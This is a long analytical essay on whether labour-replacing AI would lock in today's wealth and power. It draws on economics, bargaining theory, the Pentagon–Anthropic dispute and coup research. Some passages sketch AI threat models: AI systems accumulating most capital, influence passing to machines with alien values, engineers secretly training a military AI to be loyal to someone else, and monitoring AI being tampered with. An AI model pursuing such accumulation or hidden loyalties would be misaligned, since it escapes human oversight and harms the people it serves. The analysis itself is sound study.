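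Part of the advantage comes from access to young companies, which often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. At that stage, only founders, early staff and large private investors can own them. Founders who get rich this way also displace some of the people at the top, but this depends on companies still having human founders. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value. They concede that AI could help small savers by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small sums, but doubt that the advantage would disappear.

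Income gaps between countries could also persist. Over roughly the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers and could make them far more productive by importing equipment and methods. If machines could run without those workers, a country with a tenth of America's capital per person would tend to stay at about a tenth of its income. Oil states could do better, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf to use the region's energy. But natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well, they would not become rich relative to the others for a long time.

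In a fully automated economy, inheritance would matter more because children could no longer make up for a small one by working. Trammell and Patel argue that a family that spent its fortune could essentially never recover, so rich parents would have a strong motive to use trusts to limit what their heirs could spend. Charitable foundations could also grow enormous. American law typically requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 20% would still double in size about every five years.

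How much risk a family takes also affects how long its fortune lasts. An investment that doubles the stake in a good year and loses 60% of it in a bad one, with equal odds, gains 20% a year on average. But a family that staked its whole fortune on it every year would have only 0.4% of its money left after twenty-five good years and twenty-five bad ones. If the family staked a third of its fortune each year and kept the rest in cash, it would end the same fifty years with five times what it started with.

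The Kelly rule recommends staking one third of one's wealth on this bet. The rule picks the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means growing wealth quickly without going bust. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

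Families that follow the rule can still change rank, because their luck can differ. Suppose one family starts ten times richer than another, and each independently makes the bet above every year. The richer family has fallen behind in about 18% of cases after fifty years and about 39% after five hundred, which is not far from a coin toss. The early rich would still own nearly everything, but their initial ranking would slowly become less useful for predicting their later ranking.

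Families could prevent this by all holding a share of the same investments. Christiano makes essentially this assumption, arguing that an owner with 1% of everything also owns 1% of whatever happens to do well. So an heir who wanted to keep their rank would do best to own a bit of the whole economy. Someone trying to catch up would have to take large risks instead, and Trammell and Patel say that most who tried it would go bust.

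### Would people still pay for other people?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Trammell and Patel overlook what people want. In *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, January 2026), he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two hundred years later. Machines replaced them, food became cheap, and people found better-paid work that nobody had imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again because people value what other people make and do. He argues that listeners want a podcast from a human, mistakes included, and that cheap AI art may make human art more desirable.

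Thompson also asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everybody has all the food, clothing and services they want. Such abundance may remove the reason to fear poverty, but people would still have reason to fear being powerless.

Some evidence supports the claim about human work. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas, describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They paid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas also notes that Starbucks found it had automated too much and began hiring more baristas per shop. Imas expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality and other work in which the person is part of what the customer is paying for, but accepts that labour's share of income may shrink and claims only that it will remain substantial.

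Trammell replied in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which begins by making the objection stronger. Suppose that machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1:

$$u(K,L) = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* is the amount of human services per person, which stays at 1 because each person is one worker. Prices depend on how much satisfaction people get from the last unit. People spend about 9% of their money on human services when *K* is 1, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that they are nearly worthless. A mild taste for human company would then be enough to give workers almost all the income, even though machines could do everything else.

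Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run, mainly because "machine-made goods" will keep changing. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people invented cars and telephones, and singers still earn a tiny part of national income. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because its rivals kept inventing new drinks. Human services also take up time that people could spend enjoying new machine-made goods, so people might eventually decline a concert even if it were free.

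I find it hard to treat the Mongolian example as decisive, since all those inventions needed workers to make them.­

The example shows that people keep finding new things to want, but not what they would want once no new product needed human labour. In the interview with Patel, Trammell called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share ambiguous, and Imas said that economists lack the demand data needed to determine it.

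Trammell's best argument is that people who always want more capital, perhaps to explore space or simply to be the richest, would in time own most of the wealth. They save more than people who eventually have enough and spend their money on concerts and good restaurants. The savers' tastes would then determine what the economy produces. Imas answers that if capital became plentiful enough for returns to fall, rich people would have less reason to invest and would spend more. Thompson's objection is therefore most convincing for the early decades, while people with ordinary tastes still own a good part of the wealth. Even then, the benefits might not spread far, because a handful of star performers could collect much of the income.

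### Could accumulation stop, or pass to the machines?

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly, that would require capital to grow without limit. People will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because new machines make old ones obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips behind AI lose 30% of their value a year. If savers also want a 5% return for waiting, a chip has to earn 35% of its price every year. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70%.

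Albrecht acknowledges that robots that build robots would have the opposite effect, by making replacements cheaper. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. At a capital share of 70%, workers could still buy some of the capital out of their wages, so old fortunes would erode, but more slowly than they do now.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it "basic math", but he objects to premises they leave unstated. Apart from whether anyone would still respect human property claims, he says, they assume that people would keep owning most of the capital and would make sensible decisions about it while surrounded by far more capable minds.

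Mowshowitz argues that banning AI systems from owning property would make it hard for them to trade, and the economy would work badly. But he expects that if they are allowed to own it, they will end up with nearly everything, even if nobody takes anything from a human owner. The saving example can be used to estimate how long this might take. If an AI system and a family both earned 20%, and the AI system reinvested all of it while the family reinvested 90%, the AI system's wealth relative to the family's would grow by a factor of only 2.3 in fifty years. If it started with a hundredth of the family's fortune, it would need about 275 years to catch up. It could do so much sooner if it also invested better than the family did.

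Christiano similarly worried that much of the world's influence might pass to machines with values alien to ours before the distribution of influence became fixed. The distribution of wealth could then still become fixed, but with today's richest families among those left out.

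## Could a newcomer still rise?

Even if the rich keep getting richer, someone who starts without a fortune might still overtake them. People have mostly done this by being unusually good at something. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argues that labour-replacing AI would make such ability worth very little to the person who has it, because anyone with money could buy AI that does the work better.

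### Why the rich find talent hard to buy

A rich person can easily buy a factory, but may struggle to hire the best people to run it. Laine's main example is a pair of rocket companies. Jeff Bezos had a fortune of $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had much better funding for most of its history, and by late 2024 it had about 11,000 employees to SpaceX's 13,000. SpaceX still beat it decisively, which Laine attributes to exceptional people and an intense culture. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

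We cannot learn how often underdogs win from two cases in which they did. Musk was also already a multimillionaire, so SpaceX is an example of a smaller fortune beating a larger one, not of someone succeeding without money. But Laine's general point has support outside the rocket industry. Investors regularly pay very high prices for a stake in a start-up with a few staff, which they would be unlikely to do if they could hire equally good people themselves.

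Laine argues that talent is hard to buy because few people have it, and buyers who know little about a field often can't tell who does. Many of the best people also don't want to sell their talent. A mathematician may care more about beauty than salary, and a good entrepreneur might make a terrible employee.

AI would remove most of these obstacles, mainly because its owners can copy it. A star researcher can work for only one laboratory at a time, but once an AI researcher has proved good, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy. Buyers would no longer have to sort through thousands of unproven candidates. Competition between the copies would push the price down, and an AI mathematician would do dull work without complaint.

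Suppose a start-up employs the only engineer who can design a certain engine. It might beat a rival with a hundred times as much money. If both companies can rent the same AI engineer, the start-up can afford one copy and the rival a hundred. The AI may be a better engineer than the person the start-up relied on before, but the start-up no longer has anything the rival lacks.

How much the extra copies help depends on the work. A hundred engineers are little better than one at a short calculation, but they can test a hundred designs at once. Laine's argument is therefore most convincing where more attempts bring more success, as they probably do in much of science and business.

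### Which routes might close first

Laine reviews the ways outsiders have won money or influence, and expects science to close to them first, perhaps within a few years. AI improves fastest at tasks where a machine can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs. OpenAI's mathematical result of May 2026 fits this forecast.

Starting a company has become easier because AI lets a small team do more and enter unfamiliar fields. Laine thinks human founders could still have a role if AI remains a tool that needs somebody to direct it. But venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, might eventually do without founders and invest directly in hundreds of start-ups run by AI.

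Clever investing would probably stop working too. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, assumes that everybody will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers. Trammell and Patel also expect investing genius to stop mattering, though they allow that firms with valuable private knowledge might keep an edge for a while.

Human thinkers might be able to compete with AI for longer than scientists, because their success depends partly on moral judgement. Laine notes that Keynes and Hayek had more influence than the more technical economist Paul Samuelson because they offered people a view of the world. But genius was rare then, and if AI produced new ideologies by the thousand, a human one might go unnoticed.

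Laine thinks war has hardly been a route to power for newcomers since Napoleon, because a modern army needs an industrial base that only established powers have. Cheap drones might change that. Robot armies might make coups easier, since fewer people would have to cooperate, or harder, since software could control exactly who may give orders. Laine doubts that war or coups would bring the kind of change anyone should hope for.

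Laine gives religion only a few lines, comparing rising within an existing church to politics and founding a new one to launching an ideology. The 2025 version of the argument, in *The Intelligence Curse*, leaves religion out. That may be a mistake, because believers could well insist on a human prophet.

Politics may stay open to newcomers longest, because most voters probably want a human to represent them and politicians can make rules about what machines may do. AI could help outsiders by making campaigns cheaper, unless the most persuasive systems are too expensive for them. Laine suspects that people with political skills might do even better inside companies, where fewer of their rivals have such skills. Once AI provides the technical expertise, the people who win internal power struggles may gain more.

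Even if politics stays open, very few people can rise through it. The United States has 535 voting members of Congress and more than 330 million inhabitants. A seat is also worth winning only while the people who control the machines obey the law. Marriage and stardom, which Laine does not discuss, might also survive full automation as ways to rise, but they too would be open to few people.

### How new firms unsettle old fortunes

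Much of today's churn, the replacement of old fortunes and power holders by new ones, comes from new companies. In *How People Get Rich Now*, the start-up investor Paul Graham counted 73 new fortunes among those of the 100 richest Americans in 2020. Of these, 56 came from shares held by founders, early employees or, in two cases, founders' wives, and the other 17 came from managing investment funds. In 1982 only 40 of the top 100 fortunes were new, and at least 24 of those came mainly from oil or property.

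The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that only 18 people on the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2024, or 44 if heirs are included. This is good evidence that newcomers have reached the top, but weaker evidence that old families have fallen far, because a family can double its fortune and still drop off the list if 400 other people end up richer.

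New firms can have this effect because a few of them grow very fast. In a model from Luttmer's *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth* where young firms grow no faster than old ones, the median American company with more than 10,000 employees would be about 750 years old. The actual median in 2008 was about 75. Luttmer can explain this lower age by assuming that some firms start with a much better product or method, grow rapidly, and slow down as that advantage fades.

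Jones and Kim (2014), in *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality*, connect this turnover to inequality. In their model, successful entrepreneurs' incomes keep growing until somebody with a better idea replaces them. In a simple version, if incomes grow at a rate *g* and newcomers replace incumbents at a rate *d*, then as long as *d* is larger than *g*:

$$\text{share of income going to the top 1\%} = 100^{(g/d)-1}$$

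Suppose incomes grow continuously at 6% a year. If newcomers replace incumbents at a rate of 12% a year, the top 1% receive 10% of the income. If the replacement rate falls to 8%, they receive about 32%. At 6% or less, inequality keeps growing indefinitely. This model covers income from work, broadly defined, not inherited wealth, but it illustrates how newcomers can restrain inequality just by replacing incumbents.

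Trammell and Patel expect this churn to end once entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people can own and inherit. A human founder who keeps a fifth of a $10 billion company has a stake worth $2 billion. If investors can rent an AI founder for $1 million instead, they keep almost all of that $2 billion. If every fund could rent the same AI founder, competition might reduce the profits, but the savings would go to customers and wouldn't create a new billionaire.

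Companies might continue to replace one another as quickly as before, but this would barely affect the wealth of someone who owned a small part of every company, and people who owned nothing would have no way to benefit from it.

### Could scarcity move somewhere new?

Some critics accept that AI will make talent cheap but think something else will become scarce, and that its owners will be the new rich. Nvidia, for example, was best known for video-game chips before AI developers' demand for its chips made it one of the world's most valuable companies. The next shortage might be in electricity, chip factories or rare earth minerals. These critics consider the word "capital" too broad to be useful, since it covers assets as different as an ice-cream truck and a rare-earth refinery.

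Laine replies that power stations and chip factories are also capital, which is true but does not fully answer the objection. A new shortage could make some owners much richer than others and change the ranking of fortunes, but it would do much less for people who own nothing. A farmer whose land turned out to be the best site for a power station might become rich, but only if a wealthy investor with better AI advice had not bought it first. For ordinary people to keep rising this way, shortages would have to keep appearing where nobody expected them.

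The critics have some historical support. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology usually go to the owners of its complements, the things that become more valuable alongside it. People who bought and sold goods carried by rail, for example, gained more from railways than railway owners or engineers did. But the most useful complements often belong to companies founded with the new technology in mind, so this route would help newcomers only if people could still found successful companies.

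Cheap AI might also weaken some advantages of wealth. In a lawsuit, a rich company can produce paperwork until its opponent runs out of money for lawyers. With a good AI system, the opponent might answer all of it. Laine accepts that this could be a large benefit. But it would be most useful for protecting what people already have, and a richer opponent could still pay for more AI.

### What has happened to start-ups

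So far, AI seems to have helped people start businesses. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, divided China into 166,156 areas of roughly five square kilometres and compared areas with AI patents filed between 2010 and 2019 to other areas in the same city. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the areas with AI patents each gained about five extra new firms per quarter. In total, this was about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country. Areas with other kinds of patents saw little or no such increase, which suggests that the cause was not just a general boom in innovative places.

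The whole increase in new firms came from those with less than one million yuan in registered capital, while the number of larger new firms fell. More of the founders were starting a business for the first time, and they needed fewer partners and shareholders. People who expect AI to spread opportunity would predict roughly this pattern.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They used the tasks people brought to Anthropic's Claude to measure each industry's exposure to AI, meaning how much it could use the technology. After generative AI became widely available, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in industries with above-average exposure than in the others. The difference was only 3.8% for business applications across much broader sectors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Many of the new firms were in places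 with little venture capital. Their founders tended to come from companies that were hiring, which suggests they were pursuing an opportunity rather than escaping a bad job market.

These findings are evidence against any claim that AI has already stopped newcomers from rising through business. They are consistent with Laine's expectation that AI would help founders until it could replace them, since people ran all of these firms and used AI as a tool. A better test would be whether investors begin to launch successful companies without human founders, or whether human founders have to accept smaller and smaller stakes.

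The number of new businesses is also a poor measure of how many people might become rich. According to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs*, Americans filed a record 3.23 million business applications in the first half of 2026, 12.1% more than a year earlier, but the number of applicants who gave a date for paying their first wages fell by 18.6%. The Census Bureau expects only 5.7% of the applications to lead to businesses with a payroll within a year. The expected share was similar in September, when the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) projected 29,022 employers from 534,947 applications. For October, Market Business News' *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* reports 27,867 projected employers from 501,609 applications.

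Some of these applications are for hobbies or side projects. Others are for real businesses whose owners use AI instead of hiring anyone, so a business without employees may still be successful. But most new entrepreneurs prefer to stay small, as Business Report notes, and turnover among the largest fortunes depends on the few firms that grow very large.

### Who supplies the AI, and who gets hired

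Start-ups that sell AI products mostly depend on other companies' AI. Bena and colleagues studied young American companies whose products need generative AI and found that only 1.3% build core models, infrastructure or data layers. About 43.8% rely heavily on outside models, another 51% rely on them meaningfully, and only 5.2% are fairly independent. Building a leading model takes computing power, data and specialists that few newcomers can afford. A supplier could therefore raise its prices or launch a rival product just as a start-up becomes successful.

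Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this less of a danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek and others publish capable ones, and a start-up that can switch to one can more easily refuse a price increase. But a model that everybody can download doesn't put any one newcomer ahead, and running many copies still takes chips and electricity. Newcomers would also struggle if developers stopped publishing their best models.

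Prospects look worse for people who want to rise through an ordinary career. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that companies are using AI to replace skilled workers mostly by hiring fewer beginners rather than laying people off. Bena and colleagues point to falling employment at established American firms in the occupations most exposed to AI. Start-ups have been hiring these workers, and total employment in new firms rose 7% more in exposed industries than elsewhere. But new firms employ only a small part of the workforce.

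This evidence is about partial automation, and companies can cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Less hiring could still affect who can start a business. Founders in the industries most exposed to AI increasingly come from exposed occupations, where they learned the work they now use AI to do. If fewer young people get a first job in those occupations, fewer may learn enough to start a company, even while starting one still takes a human founder.

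## Why is a newly won position hard to secure?

Some newcomers might still rise after AI makes talent cheap. A company could end up with the best AI, a country could pull ahead of its rivals, or a small group could seize a government. For a while, each would be strong enough to alarm the people already in power but still vulnerable to them.

Two sides could end up in a fight that neither wants. Fighting is wasteful, so if they agree on who would probably win, both should prefer to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why they may fail to do so. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may have a reason to bluff. Or the two sides may be unable to commit to a bargain. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this same commitment problem pushed elites into extending the vote.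 It can become severe when one side is quickly getting stronger.

### The promise a rising rival cannot make

Suppose an established power and a rising one both want a prize worth 100. The established power has an 80% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 30% chance next year, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A fight now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to the established power and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the rising power. Fighting would waste 20 in total, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave the established power between 70 and 90.

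But nothing would hold the riser to such a split. Next year it could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so it would refuse anything less, leaving the established power with at most 40. The established power therefore attacks now. The riser would willingly promise to leave it 75, because the remaining 25 is better than the 10 it can expect if attacked, but both sides know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

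More generally, let *V* be the prize, *c* each side's cost of fighting, and *p* and *q* the established power's chances of winning now and later. It will strike if

$$pV - c > qV + c, \quad \text{or} \quad (p-q)V > 2c$$

In the example, the left side of the second inequality is 50 and the right side is 20. If the established power's chance of winning fell only to 65%, the left side would be 15 and it could wait. It could also wait if fighting cost each side 30. A bigger prize makes war more likely. With a prize of 1,000 and the original costs, a fall of three percentage points would be enough to cause war. Labour-replacing AI might bring both a very large prize and fast changes in strength, but it might also make fighting much more costly.

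A rising power can sometimes keep the peace by making concessions in advance. Suppose half of the prize becomes available this year and half next year, and the rising power gives up all of this year's 50. Next year, it could expect 0.7 × 50 − 10 = 25 from fighting over the rest, so the established power could still get up to 25 more. The established power's total could then reach 75, slightly more than the 70 it would get from attacking. This only works if the rising power has enough to hand over today, which it may not when the prize is control of an automated economy that doesn't exist yet.

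Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem: wars to stop a rival from growing stronger, attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and disputes over things, such as strategic territory, that would strengthen whoever got them. Powell (2006) argues that all three share the same basic mechanism. If so, the arithmetic should also be useful outside international relations.

### A rich firm under a strong ruler

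A firm usually grows rich under a government that has far more force than the firm does. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (2009), by the economists Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, models the choice this creates for very rich business owners. A strong ruler can stop them from stealing from one another but can also take any one owner's property. The owners may therefore prefer a weak ruler, who can do neither, and put up with constant theft from one another.

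In Russia, for example, Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the country's richest man and had been funding opposition parties when police arrested him in October 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and most of his oil company, Yukos, ended up with the state oil company, Rosneft.

The threat of seizure can deter investment even if the ruler never takes anything. Suppose a firm can spend 50 on a plant that will be worth 100, and the ruler promises to take only 20. The firm would make a profit of 30. But once the plant is built, the ruler could take 60, and the firm would lose 10. A firm that expects this won't build the plant, so the ruler won't get even the 20.

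Rulers often hold back from seizing private businesses because they want people to keep investing and need managers who know how to run the business. Labour-replacing AI would weaken both reasons. A government that seized an automated factory could have AI run it and use the profits to build the next one. So private fortunes might grow as Trammell and Patel expect and still end up with the state, unless the owners controlled the government or something else could restrain it.

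### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government's dispute with Anthropic is a much milder case, in a country where courts can overrule the executive. American defence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

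At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. He made two threats, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes among the undisputed facts. He might declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop anyone affiliated with his department from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

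Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it.

In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's motives were irrelevant. The two rulings rest on different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, but found no such requirement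 in the law before it. The dissenting judge read that second law as requiring a bad motive too.

The ban on using Claude in defence work therefore remains, but the wider ban does not. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

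The US government's dispute with Anthropic is good evidence that a government can badly hurt a leading AI company over terms it dislikes. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would let this and later administrations punish any company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

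Unlike Yukos, Anthropic kept its assets, and its owners kept their shares. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest share listing ever, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. The case also fits Fearon's model only loosely. Although Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, the quarrel was mainly about what the company would allow at the time, rather than how powerful it might become.

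### When share prices fall

A new fortune can also shrink without anyone attacking it. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen by a quarter, to about $83.46, by the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That was barely above the $83 that investors had paid in the offering.

A fall that fast suggests a ranking of AI fortunes made in 2026 could be a poor guide to who will be richest later, since much of this wealth depends on investors' changing expectations. The fall is much weaker evidence that owners are losing control, because somebody who owned 1% of Anthropic before it still owned 1% afterwards. Lower share prices let outsiders buy in, but only if they have money, and the current owners could regain what they lost if prices recovered.

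### A state that pulls ahead

This problem is most worrying when the one gaining power is a country. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It argues that both of Fearon's reasons for war, especially the commitment problem, would create a significant risk that a rival attacks first. The leading state could promise to respect its rivals' borders and share the benefits of its AI, but its rivals would have little reason to believe these promises if it would soon be too strong for anyone to punish it for breaking them.

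Secrecy could make this worse. A rival might not know whether the leader was five months or five years from a decisive advantage, and the leader could not easily reassure it without revealing valuable secrets.

Instead of starting a full-scale war, the rival could bomb a few data centres or sabotage the software, much as Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. A limited strike takes fewer resources than a war, which makes it more tempting, but it may only delay the leader and might lead to a larger war anyway.

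Countries don't always strike when a rival is about to become much stronger. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949, even though American leaders knew their monopoly would not last. Today the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could destroy far more than either side would gain. That deterrent would weaken if a state expected its rival's AI to make the state's own nuclear weapons useless.

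The leader could try to make its promises more believable by letting inspectors into its data centres, giving rivals some control over its most powerful systems, or slowing down enough that its advantage in any one year stayed smaller than the cost of a war. But each step gives away part of the lead it wants to protect. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that two countries could eventually bind themselves by building their military and police AI to obey a treaty, provided each could check the other's systems. A leader that pulled ahead before such checks existed would still be in danger.

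### Guards who could take over

A group that has just seized power must also worry about its own members. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik classified how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20, and foreign intervention 16.

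These figures leave out leaders who died in office or stepped down under the rules, so they do not measure how likely a dictator is to fall. They also cover individual leaders, who can fall while the regime survives. A general who overthrows the president may leave the army, laws and rich families in place. The data are therefore better evidence that rulers are insecure than that ruling classes are.

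A new leader's promises to allies have the same problem as a rising state's. Before the takeover, the leader needs the allies' help and promises them a share of power. Afterwards, the leader gains control of the police and the treasury and needs the allies less over time. Allies who expect to be discarded have a reason to move against the leader while they still can, and a leader who expects this has a reason to purge them first.

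The armed forces create a similar difficulty, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Many rulers have therefore kept their armies weak or divided, even though this leaves them more exposed to foreign enemies and revolts.

R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenge this reasoning in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They point out that officers who overthrow a ruler must then face the enemy they were hired to fight. Suppose control of the state is worth 100, a coup succeeds half the time, and the ruler pays the army 40 if the regime survives. Against a weak enemy, the state might have a 95% chance of surviving if the army stays loyal and a 90% chance after a successful coup. Loyalty is then worth 38 to the officers and a coup 45, so they rebel. Against a strong enemy, the chances might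 be 70% and 30%. Loyalty is then worth 28 and a coup 15, so they stay loyal.

On this view, a serious outside threat can make an army more loyal, and rulers can manage the remaining risk, for example through pay. McMahon and Slantchev think coups still happen because rulers and officers disagree about how serious the threat is. A ruler may think the army is too frightened of an enemy to rebel when the officers are barely worried.

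Their argument implies that a ruler who defeated every foreign rival would also remove one of the guards' main reasons for loyalty.

### Forces built to obey

Machines could remove the guardianship dilemma altogether if they had no ambitions and reliably obeyed their commander. The officers in the example rebel because they would gain from it, a motive such machines would lack. MacAskill expects advanced AI to let leaders prevent internal rebellion unless somebody deliberately limits that ability.

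A ruler with a machine army would still have to worry about who controlled its software. In an ordinary coup, the plotters have to recruit many officers without anyone betraying them. With a machine army, they might need only an engineer who could change its instructions or secretly train it to be loyal to somebody else. The ruler would have fewer people to fear, but each could do much more harm. The ruler might rely on other AI systems to watch the engineers, but the people who built those systems could tamper with them too.

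MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and argues that such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. I doubt that the copies would make good subordinates, since each would be as ambitious and suspicious as Stalin, who purged his colleagues. A ruler would probably be safer with guards that did not want to rule.

Most governments would also depend on outside companies for their AI, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that changing suppliers can be slow. Hegseth set a late-August deadline for removing Claude, but the department did not confirm that it had stopped using it until October 5, in a statement to the BBC reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including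 in operations against Iran.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, took the delay as a sign that AI tools are "not just plug and play". Claude was part of Maven, the main system the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. The technology chief of Palantir, which operates Maven, said however that the change had not disrupted operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). Palantir has an obvious interest in this being true, but the Pentagon did manage to drop a major supplier during a war.

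The California court's record also helps show what power a supplier has. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down, even in the middle of a battle. Its influence came before deployment, through the contract and training, which affects what a model will refuse to do. It would also have a say over the next model, and a government that lost access and fell a generation behind its rivals might soon regret it.

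A government can protect itself by using several suppliers, and the Pentagon has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. This helps less if the suppliers all set similar limits. OpenAI states that its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A ruler who wanted no limits would have to find a more willing company or build the models in-house, and would then depend on the people who built them.

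This dependence could be good for everybody else. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and machines that refused unlawful orders would preserve some of that check. But deciding what a government's machines will refuse also gives a company power, and the public did not choose the people who hold it.

### Turning a short hold into a long one

A new ruler could solve these problems gradually. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first count on only ten years in power. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders could therefore reach a point after which they would never lose power, well before anyone had the technology to hold it permanently.

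Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each stage, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. They would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. If the risk also halved at each stage, from 10% to 5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

All of this depends on the yearly risk falling. If it stayed at its first-decade level of about 1%, the regime would have a 0.5% chance of lasting five hundred years.

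Many rulers have had a decade or more to try to lock in their power, and they surely had the motive. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos as his successor, but Spain held free elections less than two years after his death. Franco could control his opponents, but he couldn't control what his successor would want. MacAskill accepts that past rulers ran into limits like this one, but argues that AI could remove several of them. Rulers might live indefinitely or choose successors whose values they had designed, and better forecasting could save them from careless mistakes. Few past rulers managed anything like escape velocity, so the case for it rests almost entirely on new technology.

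Lock-in is most likely to be interrupted near the start. During the first ten years, rulers would probably still depend on human officers and outside suppliers, and a new weapon or a persuasive new ideology could upset their plans. MacAskill thinks fear of such upheavals would give leaders a reason to build surveillance systems, which they could later use to stay in power. A court or parliament that could still enforce its decisions might stop them, but only if it acted before the ruler alone controlled the machines.

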